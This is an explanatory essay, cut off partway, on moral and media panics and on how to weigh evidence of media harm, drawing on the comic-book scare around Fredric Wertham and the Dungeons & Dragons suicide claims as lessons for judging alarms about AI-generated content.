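# What past media panics teach about judging claims that AI-generated content does harm

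## What a moral panic is, and what counts as evidence that content does harm

A moral panic is a surge of public alarm, out of proportion to the evidence of harm, about a person, group or thing that people see as a threat to society's values. Sociologists first used the term in the late 1960s for reactions to drug users and youth gangs, and soon applied it to popular entertainment. Critics warned that film, radio, comic books, television and video games made children violent, criminal or ill. Scholars call it a media panic when the alarm is about a new medium or kind of content, usually with children as the feared victims.

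Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, pictures, sound and video on request, has prompted new warnings about violent videos that reach small children, faked sexual images, fabricated clips of politicians, and chatbots that may push unhappy people towards suicide. For judging these claims, earlier alarms are more useful as a guide to which kinds of evidence held up than as analogies. People on one side cite the comic-book scare and people on the other cite cigarettes, but neither comparison provides any measurement of AI's effects.

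All these claims are about a media effect, a change in people's behaviour, beliefs or health caused by what they see, read, hear or play. Some are claims only of potential harm, a judgement that content could cause damage. Others are claims of observed harm, a measurement showing that it did. In public argument, people constantly switch between the two, often within one sentence.

### Cohen's concept and the media version of it

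In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), the sociologist Stanley Cohen studied the British reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups whose members fought in English seaside towns in the 1960s. Much of the fighting was trivial, yet one newspaper editor called the incidents "without parallel in English history". Cohen used the case to describe how moral panics generally unfold. A condition, episode or group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values, and the mass media present it in a stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians take moral positions, and recognized experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The authorities devise ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. The condition then disappears, drops out of view, or gets worse and more visible. Cohen called the people cast as villains "folk devils". Later writers use "moral entrepreneur" for a campaigner,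 expert or official who defines something as a threat and presses for action.

Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned this sequence into a checklist in 1994. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, lists their five criteria:

- concern: some conduct or event sparks anxiety;
- hostility: people cast the perpetrators as folk devils;
- consensus: the reaction is broad and fairly unified;
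- disproportionality: people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat;
- volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and can fade as fast.

Garland thinks the list leaves out the habit, which Cohen had noticed, of treating the event as a symptom of a wider problem. The guardians say "It's not just this" and go on to talk about the collapse of the family or the state of the nation's youth.

In 1999 the media scholar Kirsten Drotner described the media panic as a type of moral panic. According to Critcher's summary in *Screen Savers*, older media start and carry the discussion of the newer one. The debate is emotional and polarised, and the negative side is usually more visible. Adults talk about children but seldom ask them anything. Many of the most vocal participants have a professional stake, as librarians, critics or academics. A single case often sets off the panic, which peaks in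 some public or professional intervention and ends in an apparent resolution.

Critcher applied the model to film and found that it fit only partly. In the United States, a Catholic campaign helped to force a strict moral code on Hollywood with little resistance, which looks much like a panic. In Britain, the argument went on for decades and much of it was calm. As Home Secretary in 1916, Herbert Samuel reported that chief constables almost unanimously blamed films for a rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, when he was Home Secretary again, he told the Commons that his advisers thought the cinema prevented more crime than it caused. Both statements passed on the impressions of experienced people, and such impressions can easily change. So the same new medium may produce a panic in one country and a fairly sober argument about regulation in another.

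### "Disproportionate" compared with what?

The main objection to the concept of moral panic is that calling a reaction disproportionate requires knowing how large the harm is, and usually nobody knows that while people are still alarmed. Critics also say that sociologists have tended to find panics where conservatives were alarmed and to be less critical of alarms they shared.

Cohen took up the objection in an introduction to the book's 2002 edition. He replied that some claims can be checked by counting. If about 200 people a year obtained asylum in a country on false grounds, for example, then saying the country is "flooded" with bogus refugees is out of proportion, and rudimentary social science is enough to show it. He conceded that much of what alarms people is a matter of symbolism and moral judgement, which statistics can't capture. Garland makes nearly the same distinction. Rates,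 damage and even the size of a risk can be measured, but whether a given wrong deserves outrage is a moral question on which a sociologist has no special standing.

Even when a harm can be counted, it can be hard to judge whether alarm about it is exaggerated. Garland's example of a classic panic is the British reaction to a run of fatal shootings in London in early 2007, in which several victims were boys in their mid-teens. Politicians said there was a social crisis, while police figures showed that murder and gun crime were falling. Garland adds in a footnote that murders had risen over the previous two decades. Whether the alarm seems overblown can therefore depend on whether 2007 is compared with 2006 or with the 1980s.

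Goode (2008), in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, uses the example of LSD to defend judging public fear against the actual threat. In 1966 the chairman of a New Jersey drug commission called the drug a greater danger to the country than the Vietnam war. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a study that blamed LSD for chromosome damage, and the news spread across the country. A careful refutation in 1971 drew far less attention. Goode also points out that some critics contradict themselves. They argue that nobody can weigh public fear against a threat, but then call the fear of LSD a reasonable response to the threat, which requires weighing the two. This is a fair objection to anyone who holds both views, but it doesn't refute the first view.

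Goode also lists signs that concern is out of proportion to the threat: atrocity stories that turn out to be false, rare bad outcomes that reporters present as typical, words like "epidemic" and "plague", and bills that would suspend ordinary constitutional guarantees. Most of these reflect how heated the language is, and people also use heated language about real dangers. The false atrocity story is the best sign, because someone has to check the facts to find one.

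These writers all allow that a moral panic can be about a real problem. Cohen's 2002 introduction opens by saying that calling something a moral panic does not imply that it never happened. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, make the same point about methamphetamine, a harmful drug whose dangers news reports still exaggerated with claims such as "instant addiction". Cohen also worried about the opposite error, denial, which he split into three forms: nothing happened; something happened, but it is not what you think; and it happened, but it was not really bad. His examples include British children's homes, where staff abused children for years while officials disbelieved the children's complaints and covered up the abuse.

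Philip Jenkins had written several books on exaggerated menaces when, according to Garland, he set out around 2000 to debunk the alarm over child pornography on the internet. After looking into it, he concluded that there was a substantial amount of the material and that the problem was neglected. If he had judged the alarm only by its resemblance to earlier panics, he would have published a mistake. Calling something "only a moral panic", as people now also do with worries about AI, is a claim about the size of a harm, and that claim needs evidence.

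### Why each alarm starts from scratch

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) opens with a 1941 article by Mary Preston, an American pediatrician. Preston had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, a habit she compared to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. She reported that children who took in more of these dramas were more nervous and fearful, ate and slept worse, and had poorer general health. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted if radio plays replaced the phone.

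Orben describes a four-stage cycle named after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must roll the same boulder uphill forever.

1. **Panic creation.** A technology spreads, and people treat it as a force that acts on everyone alike and that nobody can steer. They tie it to whatever trend among the young already worries them.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain by standing up for children against an industry. They then pass the search for an answer to scientists, along with the funding.
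3. **Wheel reinvention.** The scientists start work without a theory that carries over from the last technology.
4. **No progress, and a new panic.** Results come too slowly to guide policy, and by then a newer technology has taken the attention.

The third stage explains most of the waste. Researchers organise their work around the device, so "radio", "television" and "smartphones" each become a separate subject. They first ask whether the device harms children in general. Later they ask which children, at what ages, and with what content, and eventually whether children who were already troubled seek out the medium. Then a new device arrives and they return to the first question. One researcher complained as early as 1951 that the field went through the same stages every time. Orben sees some promise in studying what a technology allows people to do, since a finding about an activity can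 still apply when the device changes.

The fourth stage presents a dilemma that Orben takes from David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time the bad consequences of a technology are plain, society has adapted to it so thoroughly that control is slow and expensive. Waiting for good evidence can therefore make harm harder to control. Acting on every alarm has risks too. The precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever offers the technology, can block benefits that nobody has yet had the chance to see.

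Orben argues from selected cases and does not test whether every new technology goes through the same cycle of panic. According to Critcher, British film went through a fairly mild one. People who cite Orben's article to dismiss alarms tend to miss that, by Orben's account, research did not end any of the old worries, and the public simply moved on to the next device. So the fact that the fear of radio now sounds quaint is weak evidence that the fear was wrong.

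Whether a fear sounds quaint may also depend on the listener's age. In December 2019, Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, surveyed 1,500 American adults, a sample chosen to resemble the adult population. From a list of 24 technologies and social changes, participants ticked those they had personally had or experienced while growing up and, in a separate question, those they believed were contributing to the decline of today's youth. Social media was blamed by 72.9%, the internet by 58.8%, television by 31.0%, radio by 5.3%, and novels by 2.1%. More people blamed the more recent items, and people were 56% more likely to blame something if they had not grown up with it. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for age. It also held among the 63 participants with doctorates, so experts may likewise be more inclined to blame a medium that did not exist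 in their childhood.

The survey told participants that children today seem to be in decline, so it recorded only what people blamed after being told this. The coefficient for the gap fell from 0.09 to 0.04 when the model took into account that some items attract more suspicion than others. The researchers randomised only the order of the questions. The link between childhood experience and blame was stronger among people who answered the childhood question first (0.05 against 0.03), which suggests that being reminded of one's own youth makes some difference.

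Protzko and Schooler make no claim about whether any item on the list does harm. Nicotine vaporisers were on the list, and 40.5% blamed them. Few of those people can have grown up with vaporisers, but nicotine is still addictive. The finding does make adult unease weaker evidence of harm, because adults would probably feel uneasy about a new medium whether or not it was harmful.

### Kinds of evidence, from weaker to stronger

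A 1989 editorial in *Pediatrics*, quoted by Orben, warned professionals not to play down television's effect on the young merely because the literature lacked straightforward, statistically validated research. An effect nobody has measured may still exist, but the same argument applies equally to radio, ballroom dancing or anything else, so it cannot help anyone decide which alarms to take seriously. That requires looking at the kind of evidence offered for each.

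Take an invented case. An app serves AI-made videos to teenagers, and some doctors suspect that it causes insomnia.

Doctors who suspect that an app disrupts sleep will probably begin with a case series, a collection of individual cases with no comparison group, such as fifty sleepless patients who all use the app. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham's clinic cases against comic books took this form. A case series does not account for the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in the population regardless of what people watch or play. If one teenager in ten sleeps badly and two million teenagers use the app, 200,000 users will sleep badly even if the app has no effect. Fifty of them would be easy to find, and their stories cannot show whether the true number is 200,000 or 260,000. Cases count for more when the outcome hardly ever happens otherwise. They also count when the content is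 itself the injury, as with a faked sexual image of a real person, because nobody needs a comparison group to see that harm.

In a one-time survey, researchers might question several thousand teenagers and find that heavy users of an app sleep worse than light users. Preston's result about nervous children and crime dramas came from this kind of comparison. This leaves open two explanations other than the app harming sleep. Teenagers who can't sleep may use the app because they are awake, or a third factor, such as a miserable home or a lax bedtime, may cause both the app use and the poor sleep. Statistical adjustment can account only for the third factors that researchers measured.

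A laboratory experiment rules out both explanations. Experimenters randomly assign volunteers to watch either AI videos or ordinary ones, so the groups differ beforehand only by luck, and a later difference too large to be luck must come from the videos. This is the best design for establishing cause and effect, and many methodologists would rank it higher for that reason. It is weaker evidence for claims about harm because an hour of viewing in a university room is a poor substitute for a year of viewing at home, and ethics committees do not allow experiments meant to cause lasting disorders in teenagers. Experimenters instead measure a proxy, such as how alert the volunteers feel ten minutes later, and have to guess whether it indicates harm.

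Long-term studies measure real outcomes in everyday life. Researchers question the same teenagers every six months for several years and see whether heavy use comes before the bad sleep or after it. This helps a great deal in working out which causes which. It helps less in ruling out a third factor that causes both, because something like a miserable home can also come before the bad sleep.

A natural experiment is a comparison that uses an outside event, such as a release date, in place of random assignment. Suppose a licensing dispute delays the app by eight months in one country but not in its neighbour. The teenagers did not choose which country to live in, so if sleep worsens first in the country that got the app first, and later in the other, there is good reason to suspect the app. Researchers can make this comparison using the medical records of whole populations, which is almost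 the only way to study rare outcomes. The method fails if something else that affects the outcome changed at the same time.

Preregistration is a safeguard that researchers can add to any study whose data they have yet to collect or open, though people usually rank the preregistered study as the top kind of evidence. The researchers publicly fix their hypotheses and analysis before anyone examines the data, which guards against selective reporting. A large survey offers hundreds of defensible ways to define "heavy use" and "bad sleep", and a researcher who tries many and reports the one that worked will find an effect of almost anything. Protzko and Schooler preregistered their survey's test of whether people blame what they did not grow up with, but not the link between blame and the year of invention, which they label exploratory. Even with preregistration, theirs was a one-time survey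 and not an experiment. A preregistered long-term study or natural experiment, on an outcome that matters in itself, is about the best evidence on media harm available.

### How big is the effect?

A study can show that an effect exists without showing that it is large enough to matter. Researchers often express an effect's size as r, which measures the strength of a relation from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Squaring r gives the share of variation accounted for. If the app and bad sleep were related at r = 0.1, differences in app use would account for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%, of the differences in sleep between teenagers. Everything else in their lives, along with measurement error, would account for the other 99%.

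Another way to picture a correlation of r = 0.1 is to split the teenagers into two equal halves by app use, heavier and lighter, and again by sleep, worse and better. If app use had no relation to sleep, 50 of every 100 heavier users would be among the worse sleepers. At r = 0.1, if both measures follow a bell curve, about 53 of every 100 heavier users would be, and about 47 of every 100 lighter users. A parent could not see that difference in a classroom. Researchers surveying 10,000 teenagers would easily detect it and report it as "statistically significant", which means that luck alone would seldom produce a relation that strong, not that the relation is large or that the app causes worse sleep.

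A small r can still reflect serious harm, though, when the outcome is rare. Suppose that some content doubled the risk of an event that normally happens to one person in a thousand, and that half the population saw it. Among a million viewers there would be 2,000 cases instead of 1,000, yet r would be only about 0.013, and exposure would account for less than 0.02 per cent of the variation. For an outcome like suicide, the useful figures are the base rate, the change in the rate and the number of people exposed. A survey of a few thousand teenagers that finds no effect provides very little evidence about whether the content raises the risk of such an outcome.

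## Comic books and juvenile delinquency, 1948 to 1955

In the early 1950s almost every American child read comic books, which cost ten cents and which children swapped and resold. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955) estimated that monthly circulation rose from about 17 million copies in 1940 to 68 million in 1953. By the spring of 1954, about a fifth of the output dealt with crime or horror. More young people were also appearing in court. Teachers, judges and clergy had already linked the two trends when the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham gave the claim medical authority.

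Wertham had spent most of his career in New York's public hospitals. In 1946 he opened the Lafargue Clinic, where volunteers offered cheap psychiatric care in a church basement in Harlem. Children came to him for troubles ranging from nightmares to theft, and nearly all of them read comics. In March 1948 the magazine *Collier's* published his findings under the title "Horror in the Nursery". He said that comic-book reading had been a distinct influence on "every single delinquent or disturbed child we studied". Senate staff later reprinted the claim in *Juvenile Delinquency (Comic Books)* (1954), the record of hearings held by the Senate Subcommittee to Investigate Juvenile Delinquency. Wertham's book *Seduction of the Innocent* came out in 1954, the year those televised hearings opened in New York.

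### Wertham's argument

The subcommittee's staff began with slides of comic book stories. In one, a girl of about eight or ten shoots her father, frames her mother and her mother's boyfriend, and winks at the reader after both die in the electric chair. Wertham brought a page in which players use a man's head as a baseball and his intestines as the baselines.

Wertham told the Senate Subcommittee to Investigate Juvenile Delinquency under oath that comics were "an important contributing factor in many cases", though he did not claim that they alone made a child delinquent. He said normal children were most at risk, since the most disturbed children were wrapped up in their own fantasies. He described four ways comics did harm. They confused children about right and wrong by showing cruelty everywhere and letting criminals win. They taught criminal techniques, such as how to steal from a locker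 at Grand Central station, alongside advertisements for knives and rifles. Other advertisements made children anxious about their skin and bodies, and he thought discouraged children were more likely to offend. Finally, the scattered speech balloons kept small children from learning to read from left to right, and he said poor readers often became delinquents.

Wertham counted any comic that showed a crime as a crime comic, including westerns and science fiction. By that definition, Superman was a crime comic, and so, in his opinion, were the overwhelming majority of titles on sale.

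Fredric Wertham and his colleagues interviewed children, gave them intelligence and reading tests, studied their drawings and dreams, and saw whole school classes. Wertham stressed that he did not ask children whether a comic had made them do something, and said that no child had ever offered this as an excuse. The judgement that comics had contributed to a child's behaviour therefore came from the clinicians, who already suspected it.

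### Why the clinic could not show an effect

Wertham told the senators about a school of some 1,800 pupils in a town that he would not name in public. Boys there had broken one boy's arm and knocked another unconscious, and 26 girls had become pregnant in a year. He said most of the young people involved were very great readers of comics, but he did not say how many of the other pupils were.

The share of delinquents who read comics means very little without the share of all children who read them. Market surveys of the time found that more than 90% of American children read comics, and Carol Tilley, a library scholar at the University of Illinois, put the share above 95% for elementary-school pupils in an article for Boing Boing. If 9,000 of a city's 10,000 children read comics, 1% of all the children become delinquent, and comics have no effect, about 90 of the 100 delinquents will still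 be comic readers.

| | Delinquent | Not delinquent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads comics | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Does not read comics | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Suppose a city has 10,000 children, 90% of them read comics, and readers and non-readers offend at the same rate, one in a hundred. A psychiatrist who treats the city's delinquents sees only 100 children, 90 of whom read comics. If comics instead doubled a child's risk and the city still had 100 delinquents, about 95 of them would be readers. If comics halved the risk, by giving children a harmless outlet as some of their defenders believed, about 82 would be. In all three cases, most of the young offenders the psychiatrist meets read comics. To tell the cases apart, a researcher also needs to study children who never come to the clinic, and enough of them to distinguish 90% from 95%.

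Frederic Thrasher, a professor of education at New York University, had made this objection in 1949. He compared Wertham to Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century Italian who thought he could recognise born criminals by their low foreheads and protruding ears. Lombroso had looked mainly at inmates. When the English doctor Charles Goring also examined people outside prison, he found the same features just as often there. Wertham claimed to have compared delinquents with other children, but, as Thrasher pointed out, he never described the comparison group or published figures from it.

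In his earlier study of 1,313 Chicago gangs, Thrasher had found some that took their names and ideas for vandalism from comic strips. But he concluded that nobody had produced acceptable evidence that reading comics had, or had not, a significant relation to delinquency. People who dismissed the worry were often less careful. Ben Solomon, who edited a magazine for youth workers, argued that all children read comics and 99% of them never got into trouble. But even if comics had doubled the risk of trouble, say from 0.5% to 1%, 99% of readers would still have stayed out of it.

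### What the senators heard

The staff printed Thrasher's article in full in the hearing record, next to a Library of Congress survey of the research, so the senators had the main criticism of Wertham. They also had a letter from Robert Felix, director of the National Institute of Mental Health, to whom the staff had sent sample comics. Felix admitted that there were few experimental data. He doubted that comics started delinquent trends in children, though he thought they might teach techniques of crime. He added that a disturbed child might be more drawn to such comics, so heavy reading could be a symptom that wise parents should notice. He did not think banning them would solve delinquency.

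Felix had no research on comics to draw on, so he reasoned from films. He wrote that a study had found motion pictures to have a harmful influence on 10% of males and 25% of females. Those figures match a 1933 study by the sociologists Herbert Blumer and Philip Hauser. But Blumer and Hauser had reported only that films were a factor in the careers of about 10% of the male and 25% of the female offenders they studied, and they had warned that their numbers were rough and rested on opinion. They also had no comparison group, as the philosopher Mortimer Adler complained in 1937. So in the most authoritative letter in the file, Felix relied on a study with the same flaw as Wertham's and presented a finding about offenders as one about children in general.

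A few researchers had at least looked at children who were not in trouble. William Healy and Augusta Bronner, in a 1936 study of 133 families, found that 88 delinquents went to the cinema at least weekly, against 42 non-delinquents. That is a real difference, but boys who are out on the streets a lot may be more likely both to go to the cinema and to get into trouble. Few of the delinquents said they had copied a crime film. In 1953 the psychologist Herbert Lewin reported on nearly 260 city boys aged 12 and 13 and concluded that heavy comic reading could be a symptom of maladjustment but was rarely, if ever, its cause. The survey gives too little detail about his method to judge how well it supports that conclusion.

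Harris Peck, who ran mental health services for New York's children's court, thought comics were unlikely to be a primary cause of delinquency, but believed that some could aid and abet delinquency that other forces had started. The Child Study Association of America, which had defended many comics, took money from a large publisher, National Comics, and one of the association's staff was also a paid consultant there. The senators were right to discount its views. They had less reason to overlook Thrasher, because they reported no such tie in his case.

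Senator Estes Kefauver asked Wertham whether comics worked like Hitler's method of repeating a story until people believed it. Wertham's reply became his most famous sentence: "I think Hitler was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry." His reason was that the industry got the children much younger. People usually quote the line as proof of hysteria, but Wertham went on to describe a comic then on sale that repeated a slur against Puerto Ricans twelve times in one story, at a time when many Puerto Rican families were settling in New York.

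### The "calculated risk"

The Senate Judiciary Committee published the subcommittee's interim report in March 1955. The senators wrote in their introduction that one could hardly question that the mass media were a significant factor in delinquency, but some pages later they wrote that they had approached comics without preconceived convictions. They were still fairly careful with the evidence. They reported that most experts thought comics unlikely to turn a well-adjusted child into a delinquent, which contradicted Wertham on a central point. They summarised Thrasher's criticism and gave little weight to children who told judges that a comic had given them the idea. They also asked for research that would follow the same children over several years.

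They quoted Felix less carefully, including his remark that comics might be instructive in techniques of crime but leaving out the first half of the sentence, in which he doubted that comics originated delinquency.

The senators found substantial though not unanimous agreement that there "may be" delinquency-producing effects on disturbed children and on youths who were already delinquent. They wrote that the country should not take the "calculated risk" of feeding its children a concentrated diet of crime, horror and violence. They said that precautions should not wait until researchers had measured the influence of comics exactly, and that publishers should remove everything that could do harm, whether or not anyone could prove that it did.

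The argument has some force as a reason to act under uncertainty. But the report gave no estimate, even a rough one, of how many offences comics might be adding, and the senators did not weigh any such figure against what children and adults would lose if the stories disappeared. Their case rested on an unmeasured possibility, and the same reasoning would have applied just as easily to radio serials or gangster films.

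Canada's 1949 ban on printing or selling crime comics was close to a natural experiment. According to the MP behind the law, the comics almost vanished from newsstands within a year or so, then crept back. If comics mattered much, delinquency should have fallen and then risen again. When Kefauver asked Wertham what the law had done to juvenile delinquency, Wertham answered that it had not worked because the comics were still on the stands, and he offered no delinquency figures. The senators also discussed the newsstands in their report but did not mention Canadian crime.

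### The case notes

Wertham told the subcommittee that he had written *Seduction of the Innocent* with the greatest scientific care and would repeat every word of it under oath. The book has no footnotes or bibliography, so readers could not check his claims. The Library of Congress, which holds his papers, opened them widely to researchers only in 2010. *Seducing the Innocent* (Tilley, 2012) compared his notes with the cases printed in the book.

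*BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, a University of Illinois News Bureau article about her study, gives several examples. Carlisle, a 15-year-old gang member in treatment for truancy and petty theft, said that a crime comic had shown him how to commit burglaries and hold-ups. In the book, his remarks seem to come from five boys aged 13 to 15, in different settings. Wertham also left out Carlisle's comment that he had learned about robbery from films: "Movies help a lot." Another boy, aged 13, was on probation for sexually abusing a younger boy. Wertham presented him as especially devoted to Batman and quoted him wondering whether Batman did such things with Robin. Wertham did not mention that, according to the notes, the boy preferred Superman, a crime title and war comics, or that the other boy had earlier sexually assaulted him.

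Wertham's book presents Dorothy, a 13-year-old truant, as an admirer of the jungle heroine Sheena. Wertham omitted her gang membership, her running away and her reading disability, and did not disclose that she was a colleague's patient whom he had never met. Gizmodo's *How one man's lies almost destroyed the comics industry* quotes Tilley on another omission, Dorothy's account of gang members taking her aunt to a rooftop and robbing her of less than a dollar. That robbery seems at least as likely a source of violent fantasies as Sheena.

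Tilley's later lecture, *Comic book readers at the center of Fredric Wertham's lies* (2019), discussed three more children. In Wertham's book, one of them, "Gerald", fires an air gun at a policeman after a robbery. According to the clinic's notes, he owned no such gun, and another boy in the group fired the shot. His favourite comics were about Captain Marvel, and he told the clinic he liked how ordinary people in them became strong. Older boys had attacked him when he was eight.

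Psychiatrists often disguise patients to protect their privacy. That might justify changing a name or age, but not turning one informant into several, which makes the evidence look broader than it was, or leaving out other explanations for a child's behaviour. Tilley also found that some of the evidence was unaltered, and the charge that Wertham inflated his numbers looks weaker on inspection. He testified that more than 500 children a year had come to his attention, while the Lafargue Clinic admitted only about 500 people under 17 in ten years. But he had told the senators that his material also came from a hospital clinic in Queens, from schools and from private patients, so the two figures cover different groups. His larger figure remains unverified.

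Wertham's argument would have failed even if every quotation in his book had been accurate, because he had no comparison group. Thrasher could see that in 1949 from the published articles alone, but it took nearly sixty years and access to Wertham's sealed papers for Tilley to discover the alterations. Her findings show that Wertham's account cannot be trusted, but they do not show that comics were harmless.

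### What Wertham had right

Wertham's concern for the children seems to have been sincere. He founded the Lafargue Clinic at the urging of the novelist Richard Wright, in a district that had no other psychological clinic, and he testified that he had never taken a fee for speaking about comics. Many of his young patients were poor and black, and he took their troubles seriously when few psychiatrists would see them. The omissions are worse because they so often concerned poverty, assault and fear, the conditions he had set out to treat.

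His complaint about racism needed no proof of a link to crime, because a comic that taught small children to despise Puerto Ricans was objectionable in itself. The senators cited a similar case from Chester Bowles, a former ambassador to India, who described an Indian friend's horror at finding his son with a comic about yellow-skinned Mongolians who drank the blood of American soldiers. People could also judge a page showing baseball played with human organs unsuitable for a six-year-old without a study of delinquency. Much of the public case against comics rested on disgust of this kind, and the claim about crime made that case look scientific, though it didn't need scientific support.

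The best-documented harm in the inquiry, now largely forgotten, involved mail-order advertisements in comics. Firms sold the names of children who replied to them. The subcommittee found that Samuel Roth, a dealer in obscene books, had bought 136,567 names and addresses from one company, many of them taken from correspondence with comic readers. One of his circulars reached a 16-year-old pupil. Investigators could trace the names from the children's letters to Roth's mailing list without relying on a theory of how reading affects the mind.

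Wertham also called for less restriction than many of his allies did. He said he detested censorship, and proposed that shops not display or sell crime comics to children under 15, which would have left adults free to buy them.

### The Comics Code and Britain's law

The senators flatly rejected government censorship, but warned that "other ways and means" would be found if the industry failed to regulate itself. Twelve publishers had tried self-regulation in 1948 by adopting a six-point code, but they accounted for only a third of the comics on sale. By 1950 nobody was checking comics against the code, although some publishers still printed the seal of approval on their covers.

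The second attempt at self-regulation had staff and more support. On 26 October 1954 the new Comics Magazine Association of America adopted the Comics Code, and its administrator, a former New York magistrate named Charles Murphy, was to have every issue reviewed before printing. The Code banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles and excluded vampires, werewolves, ghouls and the walking dead. Good always had to triumph over evil. Some rules had nothing to do with crime. Artists could not exaggerate women's figures, and writers could not treat divorce humorously or present it as desirable.

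The Code nearly destroyed the horror, crime and adventure genres, according to the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund's *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013). The Fund campaigns against comics censorship and so has an interest in this account, but horror comics could hardly have survived a rule that banned vampires and the word "horror". It is harder to judge how much the Code contributed to the wider decline in comics. Publishers and distributors had begun dropping titles before it took effect, and television was arriving in American homes at the same time. In 1951, the stepmother of one girl in Wertham's files told the clinic that the girl read fewer comics because the family now had a television. Blaming the Code for the whole decline would repeat Wertham's mistake of picking one cause out of several.

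Soldiers and other adults had bought comics too, and the Code held those comics to a standard set for children. About 200 children had written to the subcommittee to object, some pointing out that Shakespeare and Poe were also full of murder. Many got no acknowledgement until Tilley tracked them down some sixty years later.

Britain passed a law instead. American troops had brought comics over during the war, and because currency rules limited imports, British publishers printed their own editions from American plates. In a Commons debate in July 1952, the Labour MP Maurice Edelman accused them of introducing "the element of pleasure into violence", and another member objected to their "crude and alien idiom". Dislike of American culture was a common theme of the campaign, in which British Communists worked alongside teachers and clergy. In the United States, the horror publisher William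 Gaines had printed a page suggesting that people who wanted to suppress comics were dupes of the Communists, while the senators worried that the comics helped Soviet propaganda.

Parliament passed the Children and Young Persons (Harmful Publications) Act in 1955. It covers works made up mainly of stories told in pictures that show crimes, violence or cruelty, or "incidents of a repulsive or horrible nature", where the work as a whole would tend to corrupt a child. Anyone who prints, publishes or sells such a work commits an offence, although in England the Attorney General must consent to a prosecution. A court can convict without evidence that the work has corrupted any child.

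## Dungeons &amp; Dragons and claims of suicide and occultism

Wertham never compared his patients with the millions of children who read comics and stayed out of trouble. Thirty years later, other American campaigners collected cases in much the same way to argue that Dungeons & Dragons was driving young people to suicide. This time, one of their opponents calculated how many suicides to expect among players if the game had no effect.

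Dungeons & Dragons went on sale in 1974. Players sit around a table and make up an adventure together, each speaking for a character such as a fighter or a magic-user. One of them, the Dungeon Master, describes the world and its monsters, and dice rolls decide the fights.

### The disappearance of James Dallas Egbert III

In August 1979 James Dallas Egbert III, a 16-year-old student, vanished from Michigan State University. The police, and then the private detective William Dear, suspected that he had been acting out Dungeons & Dragons in the steam tunnels under the campus and had got lost or come to harm. Newspapers across the country printed the theory.

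Egbert was not in the tunnels, and there was little evidence that the game explained his disappearance. *The Attacks on Role-Playing Games* (Cardwell, 1994) cites Dear's own book to show that searchers found no game materials in Egbert's room and nobody on campus who had played with him. Cardwell was defending the games, however, and the *New York Times* reported that Egbert played often.

A year later, Egbert's family told the newspaper what had happened, and Robbins (1980) reported their account in *A Brilliant Student's Troubled Life and Early Death*. Egbert had taken a bus to Chicago and a train to New Orleans, looking for a place to end his life. He survived an attempt there, found work as an oilfield labourer, and phoned home after about three weeks. "It was never all that exciting," his mother said. His parents said they had kept quiet because Dear wanted them to sell the film rights.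 By the time they spoke, their son had killed himself, aged 17. The Morning Call reported his death in *James Dallas Egbert enters death's dungeon* (1980).

Robbins interviewed relatives, teachers and classmates, who described a very lonely boy. Pupils had taunted him in high school, which he finished at 14. At university some students shunned him after he joined a gay and lesbian group. He drank, took drugs and fell behind in his courses. His psychologist called him "completely alienated".

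People who feared for Egbert were right that he was in danger, but the game was the wrong explanation, and it obscured the real one. He had left a note in his room asking to be cremated if anyone found his body, and searchers treated it as a ploy in the game. More than four years after the family corrected the story, *Fantasy Game Turns Into Deadly Reality* (Witt, 1985), a *Chicago Tribune* report, still described Dear as the man who had tracked down a student playing in the steam tunnels.

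### Patricia Pulling and Bothered About Dungeons and Dragons

Irving "Bink" Pulling, a 16-year-old from Virginia, died by suicide in June 1982. His mother, Patricia Pulling, came to believe that a curse placed on his character during a Dungeons & Dragons game at school had driven him to it. She sued the school's principal, and a court dismissed the case in October 1983. She then founded Bothered About Dungeons and Dragons (BADD) and became the leading campaigner against the game.

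According to Cardwell, classmates denied that there had been any curse. The game designer Michael Stackpole examined Pulling's publications in *The Pulling Report* (1990). He noted that the *Washington Post* had quoted a classmate who said Bink "had a lot of problems anyway" that had nothing to do with the game. Pulling left out that quote when she reprinted the article for the police.

She also gave differing accounts of her son's last weeks. On television and in her book, she said the death had taken the family by surprise. At a seminar for detectives in 1986, she said that he had growled and walked on all fours, and that 19 of the family's rabbits had been found torn to pieces. Stackpole, who earned his living from games, accused her of deception. Grief may explain some of the difference, since a parent can recognise signs afterwards that she missed at the time. But the boy she described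 to the detectives was in severe distress, which makes it much harder to single out a game as the cause of his death.

### How the cases reached officials, police and courts

In January 1985 BADD and the National Coalition on Television Violence, led by the psychiatrist Thomas Radecki, asked the Federal Trade Commission to require warning labels on the game. The two groups called the game "a major factor" in at least nine suicides and murders, according to the text reproduced in BelieversWeb's *Press Release from Washington*. They relied on police and newspaper reports and on interviews with relatives.

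This was a poor case series. Cardwell found that one of the nine cases had no name, date or place, and that another was an accident. In three more, parents said the game had nothing to do with the deaths. Three others were children of BADD members, who already accepted Pulling's explanation. The commission passed the petition to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which decided that the link was too weak to justify labels. The campaigners' list still grew, and by 1993 Radecki put it at 128 cases, 64 of them suicides. According to Cardwell, the campaigners gave any name, date or place for fewer than 25.

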